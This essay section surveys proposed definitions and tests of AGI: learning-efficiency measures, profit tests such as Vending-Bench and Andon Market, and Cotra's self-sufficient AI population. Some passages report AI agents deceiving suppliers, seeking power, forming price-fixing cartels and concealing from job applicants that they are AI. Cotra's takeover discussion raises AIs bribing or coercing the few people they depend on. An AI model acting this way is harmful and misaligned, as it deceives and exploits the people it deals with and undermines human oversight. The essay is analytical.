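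Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem treats all problems as equally likely, while their formula gives simple ones more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also call the formula infeasible, because a system that spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none left for each. But the formula's weights add up to at most 1, so some finite set of environments accounts for 99% of the total. Learning one task also often helps with others, so a system doesn't have to spend energy on each task separately. And the formula can be a useful scale even if no system can reach the top of it.

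Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do, and can also fill the gaps where we have no skill. It doesn't have to be general. They see specialisation as an advantage, because a system that concentrates on one task can usually do it better, whereas Marcus complained that a collection of specialised systems could pass a job test.

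This definition still depends on people, who set the level a machine has to exceed and decide which tasks are important. An employer, a biologist and a parent would probably list different tasks. The proposal to measure progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks is more promising.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence based on learning. In the version that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, a system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency" across some range of tasks. The measure takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how hard it is to apply that experience to new tasks.

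For example, two programs might reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, as long as its designers hadn't built in knowledge of the game. Both would get the same mark on an ordinary exam. The difference in learning matters because general capability includes success at problems that a system wasn't prepared for. Hendrycks and colleagues give learning fairly little weight. The parts of their test closest to learning something new are memory storage and the card-sorting task. Together these are worth 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 got none of those points.

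Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says the puzzle games in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. It reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on them, depending on its harness. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, says in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games test how agents deal with novelty and ambiguity, and how they plan and adapt. But the benchmark still uses a human baseline, since it compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take.

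Speed of learning is also harder to measure than it sounds, because the ranking of two agents can depend on how long the test runs. Legg and Hutter give an example of two agents facing the same environment. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and sticks with it. The other earns only 0.2 per round while it explores for 80 rounds, then earns 1.0 per round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 rounds.

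It is also unclear what should count as the learner. *From AGI to ASI* points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's design and training process, not with the finished model. The finished GPT-5 got no points for storing new memories, but the process that produced it learned calculus, history and several kinds of reasoning. However, that process needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Chollet's measure would penalize it for using so much experience.

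### General relative to what?

All of these measures require somebody to choose the tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) claims that this is unavoidable because generality exists only relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a set of possible tasks and the probability of meeting each one. A complete claim about AGI must also specify a measure of success and a limit on resources such as time and computing power. If a claim leaves these out, Majumdar considers it undefined rather than false.

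On this view, "human-level" can't define AGI by itself because it doesn't specify which people and which tasks to compare. Majumdar calls it a sociological comparison. "Able to solve any problem" also fails as a definition, because some problems are impossible for any computer program, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop running. If you exclude those problems, the definition still depends on which others you keep.

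Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the task distribution can make a system lose its status as AGI. For example, if the pass mark is 90% and a system scores exactly 90%, replacing 1% of the tasks, all of which it can do, with tasks it can't do lowers its score to 89%, and it no longer counts as AGI. But the score has fallen by only one point, so this is mainly an argument against relying on a pass mark. The drop in models' scores on new GSM8K-style questions suggests that small changes to every task at once are more worrying.

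Majumdar also shows that no computer program can always correctly certify whether a system is AGI, even if the system is examining itself. Testers can still estimate how often a system succeeds by trying it on a random sample of tasks.

Majumdar's central claim seems right, and agents A and B illustrate it simply. But it still leaves room for objective measurement. Speed exists only relative to a frame of reference, but people can measure it very precisely once they agree on one. Similarly, how well a system does on a stated distribution of tasks is a matter of fact, even though the choice of distribution isn't.

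*From AGI to ASI* shows that the Legg-Hutter formula can still be useful without calculating anyone's score. The report uses it to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, which would allow machines to keep improving long after they pass us. Since the report is about a large gap on that continuum, it doesn't need to define either end exactly.

The report still needs rough endpoints, and it uses human performance to set them. It defines AGI as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The report limits these experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, and without a limit the experts could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one of their own.

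The report also considers what to do if "all computable tasks" seems too broad. One option is to keep only tasks of current or future human interest, though AIXI would then lose many of its mathematical guarantees. A less restrictive option is to keep every task but give more weight to the interesting ones. Either way, somebody has to decide what interests people, and could use a list of jobs or a list of things people want built, grown or sold.

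## Profit as the test

Profit is an obvious way to score a machine on what it makes and sells, because it is easy to count. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed such a test in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that the Turing test reveals nothing about what a system can do or understand. According to Analytics India Magazine, the tester in his "modern Turing test" gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

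Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* lists some of the steps Suleyman had in mind for the AI: researching a business opportunity, drawing up blueprints for a product and finding a manufacturer. He calls a system that can do this "artificial capable intelligence", which he sees as a nearer and more useful goal than AGI. In an MIT Technology Review column that Information Age quotes, he wrote that his test is about whether the machine can have a meaningful impact on the world, not whether it is "intelligent as such". He doesn't claim that people who are good at making money must be the cleverest, an idea that Gizmodo mocked.

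He also predicted that AI would be creating and selling products by itself within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. In January 2026 he was still describing the test as a milestone to watch for. By then he had added the condition that the AI must make the money legally, as Agarwal (2026) reports in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*.

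### The $100 billion clause

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract whose terms depended on AGI, so they needed a way to tell when it had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI.

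In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an unpublished 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. So the agreement added a profit condition to OpenAI's job-based definition.

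Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* calls the threshold "patently ludicrous", since AGI is a technical term. The threshold is ludicrous as a theory of intelligence, because a machine could do every job on Nilsson's list and still not count as AGI if competitors kept its price low. It makes more sense as a contract term, because investors who are about to lose their rights will want their money first. The clause refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so somebody would have had to forecast them. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit until 2029.

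The companies have since changed the terms twice. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Until then OpenAI could make that decision alone, and Microsoft worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). If the panel had confirmed AGI, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft, but Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but did not disclose it.

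The current terms date from 27 April 2026. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) both describe these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Neither announcement mentions AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the AGI clause is gone, and the wording supports them, though the companies haven't published the full contract.

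### Huang's billion-dollar app

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed that AGI had already arrived. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him how long it would take for an AI to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Fortune (2026) called this a very unusual metric, and Fridman called it "ridiculous".

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang pointed out that Fridman had said a billion but not "forever". An AI agent might create an app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, and the business might fold soon after. Huang thought that most websites of the internet boom were no more sophisticated than what an agent could now build. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

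This claim is much weaker than the headline suggests. Two billion customers paying 50 cents each would bring in $1 billion of sales, but Fridman had asked about a company *worth* that much, and nobody would pay a billion dollars for an app they expected to fail within months. Huang also called the app only "not out of the question", and he didn't name an agent that had built one. He admitted that he couldn't have predicted which companies would take off during the internet boom either. If nobody can predict such a success, it probably depends a lot on luck.

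### A year with a simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has done the most to test how well AI systems make money. Its benchmark, Vending-Bench, gives an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and manages stock. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The agent gets no human help during a run, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages according to TechFeed.

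An agent that sold nothing would go bankrupt before the year was over. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the fee for the machine is $2 a day, and an agent that misses ten days of payments goes bankrupt. The starting $500 covers only 250 days.

Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, according to Futurism. By late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was leading with an average of $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, which would put the best model at 18% of a skilled person's result. However, Andon Labs would need to pay people to play the full year to know whether they would find such a strategy.

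Opus 5 multiplied its money by 22, more than twice the tenfold increase Suleyman asks for, but its profit was under $11,000. Giving it $100,000 would hardly increase that profit, because a single vending machine can hold and sell only a limited number of drinks. The model therefore passes if the standard is a multiple of the starting money, but fails badly if it is a dollar amount.

### Real machines and a real shop

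Real businesses are harder to run, and people have done a lot of the work in all of Andon Labs' trials. Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic considered this a good preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources, partly because the business was fairly simple.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). AI agents decided what to stock, where to buy it and how much to charge, and customers could message them to ask for new items. The machines had made more than $14,000 in total sales, but a business can have high sales even when it loses money on everything it sells. When an agent asked, Andon Labs' staff would restock a machine or help with an order for a fee. The fee is a good idea because it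 includes the cost of human help in the agent's accounts.

Futurism describes one machine that did especially badly in a trial at a newspaper's office, where one agent ran the kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The system started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and ran out of money.

Andon Labs' most ambitious trial is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026 and, according to Latent Space, has a three-year lease. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that an AI agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. Luna also hired three people to work there. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna didn't tell applicants it was an AI until they pressed it, for instance by asking it to turn on its camera.

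Whether the shop makes or loses money, it will be hard to know how much of the result is due to Luna. New shops often lose money at first, and Andon Labs didn't open a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Press coverage has also given Luna's shop free advertising that an ordinary gift shop wouldn't get.

Luna also did not run the shop alone. AllMind's *AI runs this store* mentions a $100,000 spending cap and human oversight of major decisions. Luna's answers in an interview with Sherwood News described advisers at Andon Labs who help with "certain things". The shop also needed staff to serve customers, and one employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". If so, the staff were probably making many of the daily decisions that a manager would normally make, and their good sense may have saved the shop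 from some costly mistakes.

### What profit catches

Profit still has some advantages over the job-based measures. The agent doesn't have to imitate anyone, so it could run a shop in a way no shopkeeper has, or decide that a shop is a bad idea and sell software instead.

A model judged by profit also has to decide what to do. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give a model its assignment, but a shopkeeper has to work out which lamps will sell in November. Choosing well is a large part of many jobs, and a test with a fixed assignment can't measure it.

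When profit is the test, mistakes also affect later work. An agent that spends $300 of its $500 on drinks nobody wants has only $200 for the next order, and has to work with that for weeks. By contrast, a model that ruins one GDPval task starts the next one fresh. Faults that don't matter, however, don't reduce profit. A grader might mark down an ugly stock spreadsheet, but customers never see it.

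### Money, time and help

Whether an agent passes can still depend more on the rules of the test than on the agent. Suppose an agent opens an online lamp shop. It loses $3,000 a month for six months while it learns what sells, then makes $5,000 a month. An employee spends ten hours a week solving problems for it, which would cost about $1,300 a month at $30 an hour.

| Starting money | Price of the help | After 4 months | After 12 months |
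|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Free | Bankrupt | Bankrupt |
| $20,000 | Free | $8,000 left | $32,000 |
| $20,000 | $1,300 a month | $2,800 left | Bankrupt since month 5 |

The agent makes the same decisions in every row. A tester who gave it $20,000 and free help would see a 60% return after a year, while one who stopped after four months would see the business lose more than half its money. For the same reason, a few months of accounts from Andon Market would show little about how the shop will do over its three-year lease.

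A long test can also be too easy. An index fund that returned 8% a year would turn $100,000 into $1 million in about 30 years, so a program that bought one and did nothing else would eventually pass. Suleyman's limit of "a few months" rules this out. But growing tenfold in six months means growing by more than 9% every week, which hardly any business manages. Almost everyone would fail, including plainly intelligent people, so a machine's failure wouldn't be much evidence that it lacked general capability.

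Tight deadlines also reward gambling. If 1,000 programs each stake their $100,000 on a bet with a one-in-ten chance of paying tenfold, about 100 will reach $1 million without any skill. Repeating the test solves most of the problem, since a gambler has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning five times in a row. Vending-Bench averages five runs, but one lucky run by one agent is enough to meet Huang's standard. With enough agents trying, one may well meet it, and the average agent could still be hopeless at business.

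### Does lying count as skill?

A bank balance doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models deceived others and sought power in order to win. It found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, which still joined price-fixing cartels, but less often. Opus 4.8 also earned less, so a test that measures only profit would rate it as less capable than the earlier models, even though it was more honest.

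The pattern isn't consistent, though. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a later model that lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote from a competitor. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Yet Distill Intelligence, which tracks coverage of the company, summarises Fable 5's performance on Vending-Bench as disappointing. It also reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without deceiving anyone. So cheating may sometimes raise profits, but a model doesn't need to cheat to beat one that does.

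The tester has to decide how to score this conduct. METR normally counts cheating as failure, and Suleyman's word "legally" would similarly disqualify price-fixing, which many countries ban, though it might not cover the lie about a cheaper quote. To enforce either rule, somebody has to read thousands of messages and judge whether each deal was fair, so a bank statement is no longer enough to check the result.

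### Could a trading program pass?

A program that excels at trading shares might turn $100,000 into $1 million yet be unable to write an email. Suleyman's 2023 version of the test excludes such a program by requiring a retail business. His January 2026 wording, at least as Agarwal reports it, requires only that an agent legally turn one sum into the other, which a trading program could do.

The evidence of general capability in Suleyman's test therefore comes mostly from the steps, such as designing a product and dealing with a manufacturer. Making the million dollars shows that the agent did them well enough. A better test might require the agent to make money in each of several unrelated businesses, say a café, a software firm and a plant nursery, chosen after the developers had finished building it. A trading program and most lucky gamblers would fail. But somebody would have to choose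 the businesses, just as somebody has to choose the jobs in an employment test.

Profit would also still depend on the competition. Andon Labs runs a version of Vending-Bench called the Arena, in which several models sell in the same place and can trade with one another. In a July 2026 round, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, well below its $11,182 average when playing alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat it with about $7,400. Opus 5 made less because it had rivals, not because it had become less capable. If a thousand copies of a successful agent opened the same kind of shop in one city, they would undercut one another until most made almost nothing, even though customers would get more goods at lower prices.

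## AI that could build and maintain its own infrastructure

Measuring physical output avoids some of the problems with measuring profit, because the amount of electricity a power station generates doesn't depend on what its rivals charge. But generating electricity is a narrow skill, like washing plates, and a single output is good evidence of general capability only if no narrow machine could produce it.

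*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes an output that probably qualifies, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every person on Earth suddenly died.

Cotra wanted a milestone that would be harder to argue about than AGI. She also studies whether AI could take over the world. Self-sufficiency matters for the most extreme version of that risk, because if AI systems killed everyone before they could maintain their own infrastructure, they would soon shut down.

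### From power stations to quartz mines

The AIs would first have to keep the power on. Robots would need to maintain and eventually replace the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips.

The AIs could make their first extra copies without building anything. They could train smaller models to imitate the larger ones, or write more efficient code, so that more copies would fit on the same hardware. But these improvements would eventually run out, and the AIs would need more chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz and turn it into silicon wafers. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuits, would turn the wafers into chips. The chips would need new buildings and new power stations.

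As the AI population grew, it would use up the resources it relied on. The AIs would have to discover new science to find other sources of power and raw materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps protect themselves from geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks their hardware might become unrecognisable, perhaps microscopic machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

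Bacteria multiply without human help but aren't intelligent, so self-sufficiency is evidence of general capability only if it is hard to achieve. It is hard for AIs because they start with hardware that takes a huge variety of work to make, and because they would keep meeting problems that nobody had prepared them for. The test therefore partly measures the hardware. If two AIs were equally capable, one that ran on simple, easily made parts would become self-sufficient sooner than one that needed the world's most complicated factories.

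Self-sufficiency also depends on deployment. An AI might be able to run power stations by operating robots, but people might still do the work. If everyone died, the AI might not have enough robots to keep the grid running. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment a good feature of her definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who disagrees with that is disagreeing with her about what will happen, rather than about the meaning of a word.

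Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar definition in 2025. According to Coinlive, he defines AGI as AI that could continue civilisation by itself if it had a robot body and all humans disappeared. He wanted to capture the difference between a tool that constantly relies on people and a self-sufficient form of life, though he admitted it would be very hard to measure.

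Buterin's definition concerns only capability, because he assumes the AI gets a body, whereas Cotra's also requires that enough robots already exist. "Continue civilisation" is also vaguer than "make more copies". If an AI kept every factory running but let all the theatres close, people could disagree about whether it had continued civilisation.

### Inventing technology from scratch

Cotra and Buterin both let the machines start with everything people have already discovered. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has a more demanding ability in mind. He told Liron in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that human brains can "start companies, invent science and technology from scratch over time". He studies how to get a good future if somebody builds a machine that works the way human brains do.

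Testing that ability directly would mean putting machines in a world without textbooks, mines or chip factories and seeing whether they built a technological civilisation unaided. Humans have done it, but it took many thousands of years, and no individual could have done it alone.

The difference between inheriting technology and inventing it matters for language models because they learn from human writing. Byrnes thinks they struggle more the further a topic is from anything people have written about, and that they couldn't run the world by themselves. His interviewer replied that novelty no longer seems to be much of a barrier, since models can now program almost anything. Byrnes answered that models have so much code to learn from that a new program can be quite similar to existing ones.

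Nobody can rerun human history to settle this, but a tester could train a model only on texts from before a major discovery and see whether the model makes that discovery. This would test only a small part of what Byrnes describes.

### Taking away the people

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests a way to measure how close a sector of the economy is to running without people. She compares how far the sector's output would fall if all the humans were removed with how far it would fall if all the AI were removed instead.

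Removing the humans from any major sector today would cut its output to zero. Farmers have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, but tractors and combine harvesters can't run a farm by themselves. Similarly, a restaurant's dishwashing machine still needs someone to load it.

A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce some output without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would *increase* output. For example, a sector that produces 100 units a year with people and AI working together has reached supremacy if it would produce more than 100 without the people.

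| Threshold reached | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 10 | 40 |
| Parity | 70 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 105 | Any amount |

In the adequacy row, removing the people eliminates 90 units and removing the AI eliminates 60, so the people still matter more. In the parity row, the losses are 30 and 80. The two losses needn't add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% if we gave up modern machinery, even though they would fall by 100% without people.

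AI has already reached supremacy in chess. A human with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by letting their program choose every move, so the human adds nothing. Buterin defines artificial superintelligence similarly, as the point when people no longer add to productivity.

Cotra had earlier used a similar test to define the "full automation" of AI research, which is reached when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the figure arbitrary. A sector that produced 70 units without people would have passed parity but fallen just short of this standard.

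Parity is hard to interpret because it also depends on how much people rely on AI. A sector that produced 10 units without people and 5 without AI would have reached parity, even though its AI could do very little alone. If doctors forgot how to work without software, for example, hospitals could move towards parity with no improvement in the software.

The answer also depends on how long the people are gone. If every engineer at a power company vanished tonight, its power stations might still be running after an hour but not after a year. Cotra thinks that if AI agents took over all AI research today, progress would probably stop within weeks. A one-week test could therefore give a very different result from a one-year test.

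Adequacy isn't enough for self-sufficiency either. Suppose an AI population runs on a million chips, of which 200,000 wear out every year, and chip factories make 500,000 a year with human help. If the factories could make only 10% as many without people, the AIs would gain 50,000 chips in the first year and lose 200,000. The factories would have passed the adequacy threshold, but the AI population would shrink unless output reached 40% of the level with human help.

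### Six milestones

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production includes chips, chip factories, the companies that equip them, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI systems.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, if it hasn't happened already | After AI research supremacy |
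| Parity | About two years after adequacy | After AI production adequacy |
| Supremacy | Within another year | After AI production parity |

She expects AI research to speed up sharply at parity, because the field would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. The resulting AI could probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's models need. Reaching the production milestones would then mostly require building enough robots and putting the AI to work in enough places.

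It would be hard to know when AI research had reached adequacy. Cotra thinks tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field slightly over several years, but no company would hand over its research to test this. OpenAI's reports of how often its agents complete research tasks don't settle the question, because people still set the priorities and can step in when an agent gets stuck.

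### A result that an alien could check

Mining, power generation and chipmaking require a very wide range of physical and scientific skills. Cotra therefore thinks that AI with supremacy in AI production would also have supremacy in practically any physical contest whose result an alien could judge, such as generating energy or terraforming a planet. She thinks people who tried to help would be "worse than useless".

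An alien could weigh a tonne of ore without knowing anything about human jobs or tastes, but it would be a poor judge for the Remote Labor Index because it wouldn't know what a client wants from an advert.

But the alien couldn't tell from the ore alone whether people had helped mine it. The ore would weigh the same even if a thousand mechanics had spent the year repairing the drills. To judge whether the AI was self-sufficient, the alien would have to see what happened in a world without people, or estimate what would happen in one.

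A tester could run a smaller removal test by locking everyone out of one mine for a year and then weighing the ore it produced. This would show whether the mine can operate without people on site, but the mine might still rely on people elsewhere for spare parts and electricity.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. She means that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AIs could probably survive and grow for centuries.

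In 2026, Cotra discussed this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in the *Asterisk* magazine piece *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* They disagree mainly about the physical world. Lee's median forecast for AI that could build and maintain its own infrastructure is 50 years. He gives less than a 10% chance that it will arrive within 20 years, and a 10% or 20% chance that it never will.

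Lee bases this partly on his reporting about robots. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but that still hasn't happened. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but suspects that reliability, repairs and low profit margins all played a part. He expects a similar delay for humanoid robots, with 10 to 20 years between a prototype as capable as a human body and the hundreds of millions of cheap, easily repaired robots needed to replace people.

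Lee thinks robots don't yet have good enough hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up a fragile object without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Human hands have a huge number of touch sensors to help with this. Cotra thinks poor control is probably a bigger problem than poor bodies, as she believes it was with self-driving cars. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, mentioned an argument that robots might make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, much as self-driving cars use radar and lidar.

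Lee also worries about repairs. A human body can work for decades in many different conditions, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. This matters even more once there are no people to do the repairs. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes 60 hours of robot labour. The robots would spend 60% of their working time on repairs, leaving 40% for mining, building and everything else. If each repair took 120 hours, the robots couldn't keep themselves running. But if they worked for 1,000 hours between breakdowns, 60-hour repairs would take up only 6% of their time.

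Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate from a clear trend if robots were as good as human bodies and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it starts, but he didn't think anyone could predict when robots would become reliable enough.

The result of such an extrapolation depends heavily on how many robots the AIs need. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year, a figure Cotra used in the discussion, and doubled production every year, there would be about 10 million robots after ten years and 100 million during the fourteenth year, assuming none broke. So Cotra's ten-year forecast is much more plausible if the AIs need a few million robots than if they need the hundreds of millions that Lee has in mind.

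There are also reasons to doubt the trend. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that repeatedly doubling production is much easier when the numbers are tiny, and that most buyers currently want humanoid robots for research or marketing rather than useful work. Still, production is growing faster than it did for many other products at a similar stage, and more demand could lead to better factories and supply chains.

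Lee said before the discussion that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. His forecast might therefore be much closer to Cotra's under Buterin's test, which gives the AI a body. Much of the 40-year gap between their forecasts comes from Cotra's requirement that the robots already exist.

### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Even with good robots, the AIs might not know how to run a chip factory. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the industry's knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. One worker might know which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine, and thousands of others might each know different things like this.

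Cotra replies that companies may have trained AI on this knowledge before the workers disappear, because automating their jobs would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her forecast assumes that companies will automate chip factories and software at the same time, so she doesn't expect AI to have to take over an unfamiliar industry all at once.

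Lee questioned whether automating chip factories would be that profitable. He argued that machines probably already do most of the routine work, and that replacing the remaining people would save their salaries but might not make a factory much faster. Cotra expects the profit to come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can easily supply, and a shortage of trained workers could hold back expansion.

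Cotra's argument is stronger for chips than for more obscure parts of the economy. Collier pointed out that making chips also depends on mines, transport and many thousands of components, and that companies may have less reason to automate some of these. Cotra's answer is that general-purpose robots could do this work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but developers later automated coding, conversation and essay writing together by training models on a very wide range of text. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. If she is wrong, someone would have to automate thousands of minor industries one at a time.

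Cotra thinks that, instead of relying on robots, a superintelligent AI could direct laboratory research into tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that smart enough AIs would probably find some solution, but thinks it could require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but we are nowhere near building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. We also don't know how to manufacture anything like a human finger, which heals after a cut.

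### How many people would an AI economy need?

AI is self-sufficient only when it needs no people, so the hardest essential task determines when that happens. If AI production depended on 1,000 different tasks and machines could do 999 of them, AI would still need people for the last one. Lee can therefore expect rapid automation and still forecast a late date for self-sufficiency. He thinks companies will often find it cheapest to have a specialised machine do 95% to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest.

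Cotra therefore suggests a weaker milestone based on how many people an AI population would still need. In the version she put to Lee, AI does all the thinking, while people without special training wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee thinks this would be technically possible at least a decade before robots could replace people entirely, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

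Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take to fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Cotra considers it plausible that a few thousand could do it. Lee is sceptical because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables, and be on hand at a particular mine in Chile when a machine gets stuck. One person can't do all these jobs, even if each takes only a few minutes a day. Lee at one point suggested tens of millions of people, though his estimates were very rough.

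Cotra guesses that today's AI population also depends on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map every step of AI production, record what people and machines do at each one, and track how the total number of people involved changes. That number also matters for safety. AIs that needed a million people would need the cooperation of a large part of society, but AIs that needed only a few hundred might be able to bribe or coerce them.

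This count would measure progress better than a simple yes or no, because it could fall from 20 million people to 200,000 while the AIs were still not self-sufficient. Cotra and Lee could also check it over the next few years, along with the quality of robot hands and the cost of repairs. However, the count could fall either because AI improved or because people used existing AI more widely, so whoever made the map would need to record separately which tasks machines could do but people still did.

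### A factory in a video game

Researchers can already test a small part of this ability in simulation. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) presents a benchmark built from the video game *Factorio*, in which players start with raw materials such as iron ore and coal and build increasingly complicated factories, usually to launch a rocket. A language model plays by writing short Python programs that place machines, connect them and check whether they work.

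In "lab-play", the model has to build 24 different production lines. The simplest makes iron ore with at most two machines, while the most complicated needs nearly 100. The model gets all the parts it needs and has 128 steps to finish. For most items, it succeeds if the factory can make 16 of them in a minute of game time.

In "open-play", the model gets 5,000 steps and an instruction to build the largest factory possible. Its production score is the total value of everything it makes, and items that need longer production chains are worth more. The score has no upper limit, so it can keep distinguishing better models from worse ones. Hopkins and colleagues also count milestones, such as making a type of item for the first time.

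Companies have since replaced all six models tested, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but completed only 7 of the 24 lab tasks. In open-play, its median production score was 293,206, compared with 54,998 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama reached almost as many milestones as Claude, 26 compared with 28, so it could make nearly as many kinds of things, but it couldn't make them on a large scale.

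Some models were much better at following a plan than at making one. Gemini 2 could build simple automatic factories in lab-play but rarely tried to in open-play, and once spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. Only Claude consistently did research, which let it start using electric mining drills after about 3,000 steps and raised its score from about 200,000 to 300,000. The models were also bad at finding faults. They would check that each machine worked but not that the machines were connected properly, and in one run GPT-4o misused the same command 78 times in a row.

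The benchmark has no human baseline. The researchers outperformed the models in the same amount of game time, but they don't know whether a person could launch a rocket in a reasonable time by writing code instead of using a mouse and screen. This matters less than it would for GDPval, because a factory's output can be interpreted without a human score to compare it with.

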